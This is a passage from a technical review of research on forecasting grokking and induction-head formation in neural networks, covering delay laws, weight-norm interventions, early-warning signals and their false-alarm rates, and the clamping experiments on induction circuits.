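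The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training them on small subsets. One set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494, with ten seeds each. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%, an effect called ungrokking. As the subsets got smaller, final test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero over a narrow range of sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The researchers also found clear ungrokking on other modular and permutation tasks, and in most of these the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

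Near the critical dataset size, the theory allows training either to settle on one circuit or to keep a mixture of both and so generalise only partly, which the researchers call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, and at least six clearly ended in semi-grokking. In their main example, test accuracy levelled off at 83%.

Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more training. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory did not strictly require it and it may not last.

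The experiments also showed a problem with the idea of a single critical size. A network trained from scratch needed roughly 2,000 examples to reach about 70% test accuracy, but networks that started from the general solution kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplification. Their explanation also does not predict how long the delay will be, and it relies on weight decay, although grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay.

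### How large must a network be?

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, based their prediction on learning speeds instead of efficiencies. Grokking requires a network to memorise its examples before it generalises. They trained small transformers on modular division and measured how long each size of network took to generalise, and how long it took to memorise the same amount of information in random labels. Small networks generalised first and showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. As the networks grew, memorisation sped up more than generalisation did, and the delay appeared near the size where the two times crossed.

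For ten primes between 97 and 139, the crossing point had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the smallest size at which all ten seeds grokked. But the crossing point typically overestimated that size by about 48%, and the error changed with the training settings.

Song and Ye then fitted formulas to the two times and extrapolated them to larger primes. The formulas implied that above a prime of about 168 the two times never cross, so no size of network should grok consistently. But they found five cases of consistent grokking above that value, at 173, 181 and 191, and none among the sizes they tried at 193, 197 and 199. The 95% interval for their estimate ran from 149 to 193, so the observed boundary lies just inside it. The extrapolation is a real, though rough, forecast of whether a delay will occur in untried settings, and making it requires many completed runs.

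### Which frequencies win?

He and colleagues, who theorize that small initial advantages decide which frequency dominates each neuron, derive that result from how a neuron's input and output weights fit together. If a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) as input and squares it, the result includes a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. If the neuron's output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + ψ), the useful part of its contribution is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c) + 2φ − ψ). This is largest at the right answer only if ψ = 2φ.

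The cosine of the mismatch 2φ − ψ controls how fast a frequency grows, and its sine controls how fast the phases turn towards alignment. A badly aligned frequency therefore spends early training turning while a well-aligned one is already growing. A researcher can in principle use the initial weights to predict what each neuron will compute, at least under the theory's assumptions.

In an experiment with modulus 23 and a quarter of the pairs held out of training, He and colleagues explain the three stages of grokking by the balance between loss minimisation and weight decay. Loss minimisation dominates first, and the network memorises with a mixture of frequencies. Then both act together, so the leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay shrinks the others, which makes the test loss drop sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly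 approaches 100%. They inferred these stages from the training curves and did not prove them.

### How long does the delay last?

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the delay itself. They assume that the network memorises with large weights and that weight decay must shrink these to the smaller size of the general solution. A quantity that shrinks by a fixed small fraction γ at each step takes about ln(start/end)/γ steps to fall from one value to another. The delay should therefore be roughly

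(1/γ) × ln(V at memorisation / V after grokking),

where V is the squared weight norm. Across 49 runs with seven different moduli, the calculated delay had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured one. The formula also accounts for an odd pattern in which the average delay fell from 2,086 steps at modulus 53 to 585 at modulus 127. With larger moduli, the networks memorised with smaller weights and ended with larger ones, so the weights had less far to shrink.

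The formula needs the norm after grokking, which isn't known until the delay is over. Truong and colleagues therefore also built a version that estimates the delay at memorisation, with a mean error of 34.6% over 60 seeds. In one repeated setting the delay was 1,000 ± 186 steps, so the average of a few earlier runs would probably have predicted the next delay better. A formula is more useful for settings that nobody has tried. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) also links grokking time to how fast the norm shrinks rather than to its starting size. In 14 runs with varied settings, those whose norm shrank faster grokked sooner, but the norm at memorisation had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the grokking time.

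These results might suggest that a network groks when its norm falls to some critical value. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested that by intervention. In ordinary training on addition modulo 59, a simple network without attention heads grokked at a norm of about 55, and this value varied by only 1–2% with the amount of training data. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level:

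| Held norm, relative to the usual value | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm level, so 55 was not a threshold. Between relative norms of 0.85 and 1.15, the time to grok grew exponentially, roughly doubling with each increase of 0.1. Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because training soon restored the usual norm. None of the networks at the highest norm had grokked by step 20,000, and the researchers had earlier taken this as evidence that a high norm prevents grokking. They changed their minds after running the experiment for longer.

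The large, regular effect of this intervention is weaker evidence of a cause than it would normally be, because enlarging the weights also enlarges the logits. Large logits can themselves slow learning, since a network that is almost certain of its training answers gets very little gradient from them. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the effect of the logits from that of the weight norm by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss while holding the norm fixed.

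At modulus 59, raising the norm by 15% lengthened the time to grok from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Returning the logits to their usual size while keeping the norm raised removed 83% of the increase at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97. With the usual loss, then, the higher norm delayed grokking mostly by changing the size of the logits. With a squared-error loss, raising the norm had about half the effect, and the size of the logits did not explain it.

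Truong also repeated the runs at the highest norms with more precise arithmetic. At 25% above the usual norm, the networks had grokked after about 25,000 steps in ordinary precision but did not grok within 60,000 steps at the higher precision, so rounding errors had apparently helped them grok. This leaves open whether a very high norm only delays grokking or can prevent it.

The delay law may not extend to ordinary language models. Most of these use layer normalisation or something similar, which rescales activations to a standard size and so weakens the link between weight size and output size. When Truong and colleagues added layer normalisation to a one-layer transformer, no single weight norm cleanly controlled the delay.

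### Other modular operations

Even within modular arithmetic, a measure that works for one operation can fail for another. Furuta and colleagues found in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that restricted loss does not suit modular subtraction, and they use two other Fourier statistics. One measures the share of frequencies that are strong and is a good indicator for addition. The other measures how evenly each frequency is divided between its cosine and sine parts and works better for multiplication.

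This may be because the natural waves of multiplication follow logarithmic order, so each one spreads over many frequencies when the numbers are in ordinary order. The number of strong frequencies is then a poor measure of progress. But replacing x with −x either leaves each wave unchanged, in which case it contains only cosines, or reverses its sign, in which case it contains only sines. An imbalance between sines and cosines can therefore reveal structure that counting strong frequencies misses. For polynomials that do not factor, Furuta and colleagues found no clear Fourier pattern.

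### Combining permutations, and a dispute about how

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the trigonometric account to groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Their main example was the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must give their combination. A representation assigns a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency corresponds to a different representation.

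According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying the product by the inverse of c's matrix and adding up the diagonal entries of the result. The score is highest for the correct c. Their progress measure, logit similarity, is the correlation between the network's logits and the scores that a given representation would produce.

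In their main run, only two of the six non-trivial representations mattered. The "sign" representation had a final logit similarity of 0.51 and the "standard" representation 0.77, and together they explained 85% of the variation in the logits. The network learned the first around epoch 250 and the second only around epoch 50,000. The early rise in the sign representation's logit similarity would have been a poor predictor of later success, because that representation shows only whether a reordering amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps, which leaves 60 candidates tied for first place.

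A researcher can track all six representations without knowing which ones the network will use. However, the number of representations a network learns and the order in which it learns them vary between seeds, so a curve from one run does not reliably predict the curve from another.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) argues that such networks sort reorderings into cosets rather than multiplying matrices. Cosets are equal-sized blocks defined by a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the 24 reorderings that send the first object to third place form a coset. On this account, neurons detect which cosets a and b belong to, and the network combines this information to find the answer.

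The standard representation shows how both accounts can fit the same logits. Its score for c is the number of objects that c sends to the same place as the right answer, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that is one swap away scores 2. A network could obtain this count by multiplying matrices or by checking, for each object and place, whether the combination belongs to the coset that sends that object there. Logit similarity would rise in the same way with either method, so it can track what the network has learned to output even if Chughtai and colleagues are wrong about how the network computes it. A measure based on finding matrix products inside the neurons would depend much more on which account is right.

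Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). Their test, stricter than a good fit, was whether they could use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network with less computation than checking every pair of inputs. With their combined account, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on the reorderings of five objects. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

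## Can grokking be foreseen without knowing the mechanism?

Researchers can compute restricted loss or logit similarity only after working out how a similar network solves the task. General signals don't require this knowledge, because they use quantities available in every training run, such as the loss, the gradients or the spread of the activations. If one of these signals reliably predicted grokking, developers could also try it on abilities that nobody has reverse-engineered.

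### Early oscillations in the loss

*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, by Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), was an early attempt. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 and on combining reorderings of five objects, over a grid of learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and weight decays. They reasoned that a network crossing a narrow valley in the loss surface bounces between the steep sides while moving slowly along the floor, so its training loss oscillates. They removed the slow trend from the training loss over the first 400 steps and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations, which is essentially their variance.

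A map of this energy across the grid resembled a map of test accuracy at step 10,000. One network took about 7,000 steps to generalise, so a reliable prediction at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps in advance.

The method is meant to predict whether a run will generalise, not when, and the evidence for it is thin. Notsawo and colleagues relied mainly on the resemblance between the maps and gave no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. They also counted every run that generalised as grokking, even if there was no delay. Because they compared runs with different learning rates and weight decays, the oscillations may partly reflect those settings, which the researcher already knows. They gave up on a run if it had not generalised 1,000 steps after the time expected for its amount of training data, and they acknowledge that such a run might still have grokked later.

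### The commutator defect

A more recent signal, the commutator defect, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, computes it as follows:

1. Save the current weights and draw two random batches of training examples, A and B.
2. Take a small gradient step on A, then one on B.
3. Go back to the saved weights and take the steps in the opposite order.
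4. Measure the distance between the two end points, and divide it by the product of the lengths of the A step and the B step, both taken from the saved weights.

In an invented example, a network has two weights, x and y, both equal to 1. The loss is xy on batch A and x on batch B, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the weights. Stepping on A and then B leads to (0.8, 0.9), while B and then A leads to (0.8, 0.91). Dividing the gap of 0.01 by the product of the step lengths, 0.141 and 0.1, gives a defect of about 0.71. If the loss on A were x + y, both orders would lead to (0.8, 0.9) and the defect would be zero. The order matters only where the gradient changes with the weights, so the defect measures curvature in the loss surface.

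Xu repeats the measurement with several pairs of batches and takes the median. The alarm goes off when this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the run's first three measurements. The calculation needs no test examples and no theory of the solution.

On four modular operations that grokked, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90% in all 12 runs at the main learning rate. Xu (2026) then tried two other tasks in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and reports how deeply nested each position is, after training on only 50 strings. The event to be predicted was 98% test accuracy in three consecutive tests.

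Twelve of the 13 SCAN runs grokked. The alarm went off 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of them and never went off in the twelfth. Fifteen of the 16 Dyck runs grokked, and the alarm went off 200 to 65,000 steps before grokking in all 15.

These leads depend heavily on how the event is defined. For part of the analysis, Xu defined it as the first test with at least 95% accuracy. That definition cuts the mean lead from about 4,700 steps to 800 for the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 for three SCAN runs. One Dyck run at the highest learning rate first passed 98% accuracy at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but its accuracy then fluctuated until step 11,900. Its lead is 11,000 steps under the stricter definition and zero under the looser one.

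### Does the alarm date the event?

Xu also fitted a power law in which lead time grows as a power of grokking time, with exponents of 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. Xu takes exponents above 1 to mean that the warning is better in slower training runs, since the lead time makes up a larger share of the run.

However, the lead is itself calculated from the event time, so an exponent above 1 can arise without any forecasting skill. Suppose, as an invented example, that an alarm goes off at step 500 of every run. If one run groks at step 2,000 and another at step 100,000, the leads are 1,500 and 99,500 steps, and the exponent is

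ln(99,500 / 1,500) / ln(100,000 / 2,000) ≈ 1.07.

If the faster run grokked at step 1,000 instead, the exponent would be 1.15. An alarm based only on the step count, with no information about the network, can therefore produce exponents like those Xu found. The close fit is also unsurprising, because when the alarm comes early, the lead time nearly equals the time of the event itself. The exponents also depend on which runs are included. An earlier fit to Dyck, with three learning rates instead of six, gave 0.91.

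The individual runs show how little the alarm step reveals about the grokking step:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.001 (fastest) | 800 | 1,700 | 2.1 |
| SCAN, 0.00001 (slowest) | 3,000 | 115,000 | 38 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 | 15 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 | 22 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 | 38 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 | 2.1 |
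| Dyck, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 | 3.6 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 | 44 |

Between the two SCAN runs, the grokking time grew 68-fold, while the alarm time grew less than fourfold. The three Dyck runs at 0.001 differed only in seed, and the alarm came at the same step in all three, but the slowest took more than twice as long to grok as the fastest. At 0.0001, the run with the earliest alarm was the last to grok.

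Xu suggests using the power law to estimate when generalisation will follow an alarm, but the formula contains the grokking time, the very quantity to be estimated. Solving the SCAN formula for an alarm at step 1,000 gives two grokking times, about step 2,600 and step 33,000. For the slowest run, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which is more than the run took to grok.

### Runs that never grok

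Xu's modular experiments included two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, that never grokked. The defect still rose to 30–50 times its baseline in those runs, well past the tenfold threshold. It rose further in the runs that grokked, to at least 513 times the baseline, but Xu reports that this difference separated the two groups only in retrospect, because their curves overlapped early in training. The defect also grew comparably when Xu trained networks on the four grokking operations without weight decay, and those networks did not generalise on the usual schedule.

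The SCAN and Dyck experiments do not remove this doubt. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but that count means only that none of the controls grokked, which leaves open whether any of them triggered the warning.

Xu calls the rise in the defect necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The alarm, however, is not necessary, since one SCAN run grokked without it. In the modular experiments, Xu trained 72 networks on the four grokking operations across six learning rates, and fitted the power law to the 43 grokking runs with a detectable onset. At high learning rates, the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, close to the alarm's fixed minimum, and any alarm came at roughly the same time as grokking.

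Evidence from interventions is mixed on whether the defect helps cause grokking. On Dyck, pushing the weights once in the direction identified by the defect brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented grokking within the training budget, but milder noise brought it forward to about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in ordinary runs. On modular arithmetic, repeated pushes made no difference in 27 runs, even at 500 times the size of an ordinary gradient step.

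For the opposite test, Xu found the few directions in which the weights had mostly moved in an earlier run, then removed the part of the gradient outside them. This delayed grokking on SCAN and Dyck. On modular arithmetic it prevented grokking in all 12 runs, but so did restricting training to 16 random directions. Partial removal showed a clearer difference. Removing 75% of the gradient outside the learned directions delayed grokking by 600–800 steps, while using random directions at intermediate strengths had almost no effect. These experiments show that grokking needs movement in particular directions. They are weaker evidence about the defect itself, because they change the training steps as well as the curvature.

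### Signals from the network's activations and outputs

Other general signals are based on how a network arranges examples internally. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) measures how well the activations just before the output separate examples with different answers. Each answer has a centre, which is the average activation of the held-out examples with that answer. ILDR is the mean squared distance between centres divided by the mean squared distance of examples from their own centre. If two examples with one answer lie at 0 and 10 on a line and two with another answer lie at 2 and 12, the centres are 5 and 7 and the ratio is 4/25, or 0.16. If the examples at 0 and 2 share one answer and those at 10 and 12 share the other, the ratio is 100.

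The alarm goes off when ILDR reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. For multiplication modulo 97 with eight seeds, this happened 950 ± 250 steps before test accuracy passed 95%. The lead was 2,900 steps in a single run on modular division and 14,800 steps in a single run on composing permutations of five objects.

Unlike the commutator defect, ILDR gives some information about how grokking time differs between seeds. Across those eight runs, the grokking step had a standard deviation of about 470 steps, so adding the average lead to each alarm would have predicted it more accurately than using the average grokking step. The advantage was smaller in another five runs, with standard deviations of about 600 steps for the lead and 720 for the grokking step. In those five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%.

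With 40% of the table used for training, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50% it came at the same step. Golwala attributes this to internal reorganisation and generalisation happening almost together when data is plentiful. The choice of baseline is another likely reason, because these runs grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, just as the alarm's reference value was being set.

ILDR also requires the correct answers to held-out examples, which a developer could use to compute the test loss directly. Golwala compared ILDR with the weight norm and a running average of the gradient, but not with the test loss. The experiments also included no control runs that never grok. When Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold at the alarm, two of three runs failed to grok within 20,000 steps, so a change in training can delay or prevent grokking even after a correct alarm.

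A related signal, spectral entropy, can be computed without the answers. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly the activations vary across directions, from 0 (all the variation lies in one direction) to 1 (it is spread equally over all of them). In all ten seeds, this entropy fell below about 0.61 before grokking, by 1,020 steps on average. The paper also fits a formula for the time remaining, which forecast grokking an average of 12,370 steps ahead, with a 95% interval of ±6,000 steps.

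Preventing the entropy from falling delayed grokking by about 8,300 steps, even when the researchers matched the weight norm to that of ordinary runs. This is good evidence that the entropy reflects something grokking depends on. But in simpler networks without attention heads, the entropy fell and no grokking followed, so forecasts based on it would have been false alarms.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports both lead time and false alarms. Its method tracks the probabilities that a network gives to the right answers on 100 fixed training examples. Within each short window of training, it fits a linear rule for how the distribution of these probabilities changes. A large error means that the network's behaviour has stopped changing in a simple way. The main alarm requires the error to exceed ten times the run's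 baseline in two consecutive windows.

They tested the alarm on new seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| Error above 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Error above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

The main rule had a median lead of 1,068 steps, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426. On a different group of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and caught none of the grokking runs. The underlying score still separated grokking from non-grokking runs well there, with an AUROC of about 0.93 (the chance that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a non-grokking one). A score can therefore rank runs well without providing a dependable threshold for an alarm. Wang and colleagues present the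 signal as a way to find stretches of training worth inspecting, not as a universal predictor.

### When the training recipe changes

A monitor may also work on the runs used to build it but fail when the training method changes. Howe tested this with 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. In some runs, interventions held the weight norm at a chosen level or added a training objective that shaped the network's internal representations. These interventions changed the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

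The alarms worked well under familiar conditions. A forecaster that combined several signals, chosen with the mechanism in mind, gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds, about 60% of the delay. It raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. On new runs, for which Howe had registered predictions in advance, the median lead was 18,000 steps.

Howe then built the forecasters using only ordinary runs and tested them on the runs with interventions. The median lead of the alarm based on weight norm fell to zero. The interventions held the norm at levels where ordinary runs never generalised, and, as in the norm-holding experiments described earlier, no single norm marked the moment of grokking. The combined forecaster's median lead also fell to zero. It had avoided false alarms by checking whether conditions such as the norm looked right for grokking, and the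 interventions changed those conditions.

A simpler probe of what the network's representations contained kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but alone it was prone to false alarms in runs that looked like grokking but never generalised. Howe therefore also required the norm to lie within a workable range, taking the limits from earlier work on the mechanism instead of fitting them to the ordinary runs. The combined test kept a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay, and missed no grokking runs. The norm requirement helps by screening out unsuitable runs, since the combined test's lead was no longer than the simple probe could achieve.

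A signal that required no labels looked much better at first, with a lead of 34,200 steps on validation runs. It then failed a registered test on new runs, raising false alarms where the network had formed the wrong structure. Howe examined individual runs and found that the signal was responding largely to the intervention rather than to the approach of grokking. The intervention had changed both the signal and when grokking occurred, so the signal appeared to predict the timing.

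Knowing the mechanism did not make grokking predictable in every case. In one set of modular-arithmetic runs, some networks had formed the right structure but could not generalise for another reason. No forecaster kept false alarms to 5% on these runs, because the blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before grokking. Swaroop's networks with mislabelled examples pose the same difficulty. Alarm thresholds fitted to either arithmetic or handwritten digits also failed on the other task.

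## What does the bump in the loss curve say about induction heads?

Unlike grokking, which mostly happens in artificial experiments, induction heads form in ordinary language models, and their formation is visible in the training loss. A loss curve normally flattens during training, but early on there is a short stretch where it becomes steeper again. The Anthropic study *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls this stretch a bump and links it to a circuit of two attention heads.

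### The two-head circuit

Suppose a text contains the words "red fox saw red", with one token per word. A network that continues the pattern will predict "fox", because "fox" followed "red" the first time. The circuit does this in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "fox" now also carries the information that "red" came just before.
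2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "red" attends to the position that carries "red came just before". It copies "fox" from there and raises the logit of "fox" as the next token.

The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so the circuit implements a general rule rather than a table of memorised pairs.

The circuit needs two layers because the second head relies on information that an earlier head has to supply. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position it could attend to, and it attends most where the query and key match. In the first layer, the key at "fox" contains nothing about "red", so the query from the second "red" has nothing to match there until an earlier layer adds that information. Two heads in the same layer cannot form the circuit because they run in parallel,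 so neither can use the other's output.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this account in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' article. He replaced each head's learned attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. A simple matching rule preserved about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and another 10% when the rule also matched on the last two tokens. The induction head therefore does more than the simple rule describes.

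Some networks may build the circuit differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the earlier head copies the position of the first "red" and the induction head then attends to the token after it. A monitor that tracks only previous-token heads could miss this version of the circuit.

### Two scores

Olsson and colleagues look for induction heads by giving the network a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of attention it gives, from each token, to the token that followed that token's earlier occurrence. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well just by attending to words that would plausibly come next. An induction head must also copy, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to. This second test rules out a few heads in the larger networks that matched prefixes well but failed to copy.

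The in-context learning score measures how much the network's predictions improve when it has more preceding text. It is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, averaged over many texts. (The paper's formal definition reverses the subtraction, but its main results use this sign.) The score is in nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms. A score of 0.4 nats means the network typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

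### What happened in 34 transformers

Olsson and colleagues tracked both scores in 34 transformers, which ranged from one-layer networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights. In networks with more than one layer, three things happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training:

- The in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and then stayed there.
- Induction heads formed, as the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly.
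- The loss curve showed its bump, the only stretch of training where it was not convex.

In the large models, this window came 1–2% of the way through training. One-layer networks showed none of the three changes.

The predictions for individual words changed as expected from the circuit. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the networks got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

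The scoring rule is unlikely to have created this jump, because the in-context learning score has no threshold and choosing positions other than 50 and 500 made little difference. But the score only compares the loss at token 50 with the loss at token 500, and it ended up at roughly 0.4 in networks of very different sizes. Large models gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which lowers the loss at both positions. A flat score after the bump therefore doesn't show that the network has stopped improving, or that it still uses the same mechanism.

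### Smeared keys

If induction heads cause the improvement, a change that makes them easier to build should bring it forward. Olsson and colleagues made such a change. The circuit needs its first layer only to get information about the preceding token into each key, so they supplied that information directly by blending each key with the one before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

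Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In "red fox saw red", the key at "fox" now includes part of the key for "red". A single head can match that part to the second "red" and copy "fox", without relying on an earlier layer.

The hypothesis implied that one-layer networks with these "smeared" keys should go through the transition, and that deeper networks might go through it sooner. Olsson and colleagues also reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

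The results matched the hypothesis. The one-layer network with smeared keys went through the transition, and a control network trained identically but without them did not. The two-layer network with smeared keys went through it earlier than its control. The researchers report smeared-key results for only these two sizes, so the experiment provides little evidence about large models.

This prediction comes from a mechanism and would have been hard to make from loss curves alone. It covers whether the transition will happen and whether it will shift earlier or later, but not the step at which it will happen. The result also counts against a rival explanation, that the bump marks the point at which a network learns to combine its layers in general and that induction heads are only one consequence. A one-layer network has no layers to combine, yet it went through the transition once it had smeared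 keys. In larger networks, other circuits that span several layers could still form at the same time and account for part of the improvement.

### Causes in small networks, correlations in large ones

The most direct evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning comes from removing them. At successive checkpoints of the small networks, Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero, kept all attention patterns fixed, and measured the in-context learning score again. In small attention-only networks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training.

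Most transformers also have layers of neurons, which interact with the heads and make the results harder to interpret. The researchers are confident that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small transformers with these layers, but they consider the evidence that induction heads are its main source only suggestive.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did not remove heads from its full-scale models, which had between 13 million and 13 billion weights, so the evidence for those models is mainly that the changes coincide. The timing is also coarse. Each model had about 15 checkpoints, at doubling intervals. One came at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one fell inside the window. Induction heads could have formed some way before or after the score rose, and these checkpoints would not show the gap.

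The 34 networks are also not independent tests, because all the networks trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, and each was trained only once. If something in that stretch of the data set off the transition, it would have done so in every network at about the same time. The researchers repeated the small-network runs on a dataset of books and saw the same kind of transition, which makes a peculiarity of one dataset a less likely cause. A forecaster would also need to know how much the timing varies with the seed or the order of the data, which these runs don't show.

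Induction heads are already forming when the loss curve steepens, so the bump comes too late to predict the transition. The prefix-matching score rises in the same window. Predicting the transition requires a quantity that changes sooner, and researchers have since tried to build equations and warning systems from such quantities.

### Which part of the circuit sets the timing?

A natural explanation for the abruptness is that each part of the circuit is of little use until the others exist. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this by supplying some of the parts and letting the network learn the rest.

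Their two-layer transformer was given two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture from the same class as one of the first two. It had to predict the third picture's label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to get them from the context. Its accuracy first settled at about 50%, because it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not to match the pictures. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

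A simplified version of their toy model shows how a plateau can arise. Suppose the output is the product of three strengths, a, b and c, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training then increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) × bc. This expression is about 0.01 if all three strengths are 0.1, but 0.9, about 90 times as large, if a is still 0.1 and b and c are already 1. The loss therefore changes little while all three strengths are small, and as they grow, they speed each other up.

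In the real network, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed some of the activations at the values that a working circuit would produce, kept them there throughout training, and watched how the loss fell as the network learned the remaining parts:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
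| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

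The plateau almost disappeared only when the network had a single part left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the sudden drop in loss: the previous-token step, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work focused on the first two and tended to treat copying as easy.

Attention to the previous token is a common progress measure for induction heads, but in the second row of the table, supplying it perfectly from the first step left the shape of the curve much the same. A previous-token head is therefore not a reliable sign that the transition is close, since a network can have one and still have most of the learning ahead of it.

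The three parts also explain why the timing depends on the data. The transition came later when the researchers added more classes of picture or more labels. Clamping showed that more classes slowed the matching but not the copying, while more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. Because each part learns much faster alone than the full circuit does, Singh and colleagues suggest that short experiments on single parts might predict how a change in the data will affect a long run, though they did not test this.

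Their network also formed more induction heads than the task required. Removing any one head except the strongest made almost no difference, although several of the others could each do the task well alone. Removing one head at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did, can therefore understate what a head is able to do. Networks restricted to a single head in the second layer learned the task somewhat later, so the extra heads did have some effect on timing.

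### Does a simpler strategy help or hinder?

Before their induction heads form, these networks often use a simpler strategy for a long time, such as choosing at random between the labels in the context. It matters for forecasting whether that plateau is a step towards the circuit or an obstacle to it, but two studies reach opposite conclusions.

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) used a similar labelling task with eight labelled items in each context and 32 possible labels. The network had two single-head attention layers, followed by a classifier that chose the label. It first learned to choose some label from the context, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8, and then abruptly learned to choose the right one.

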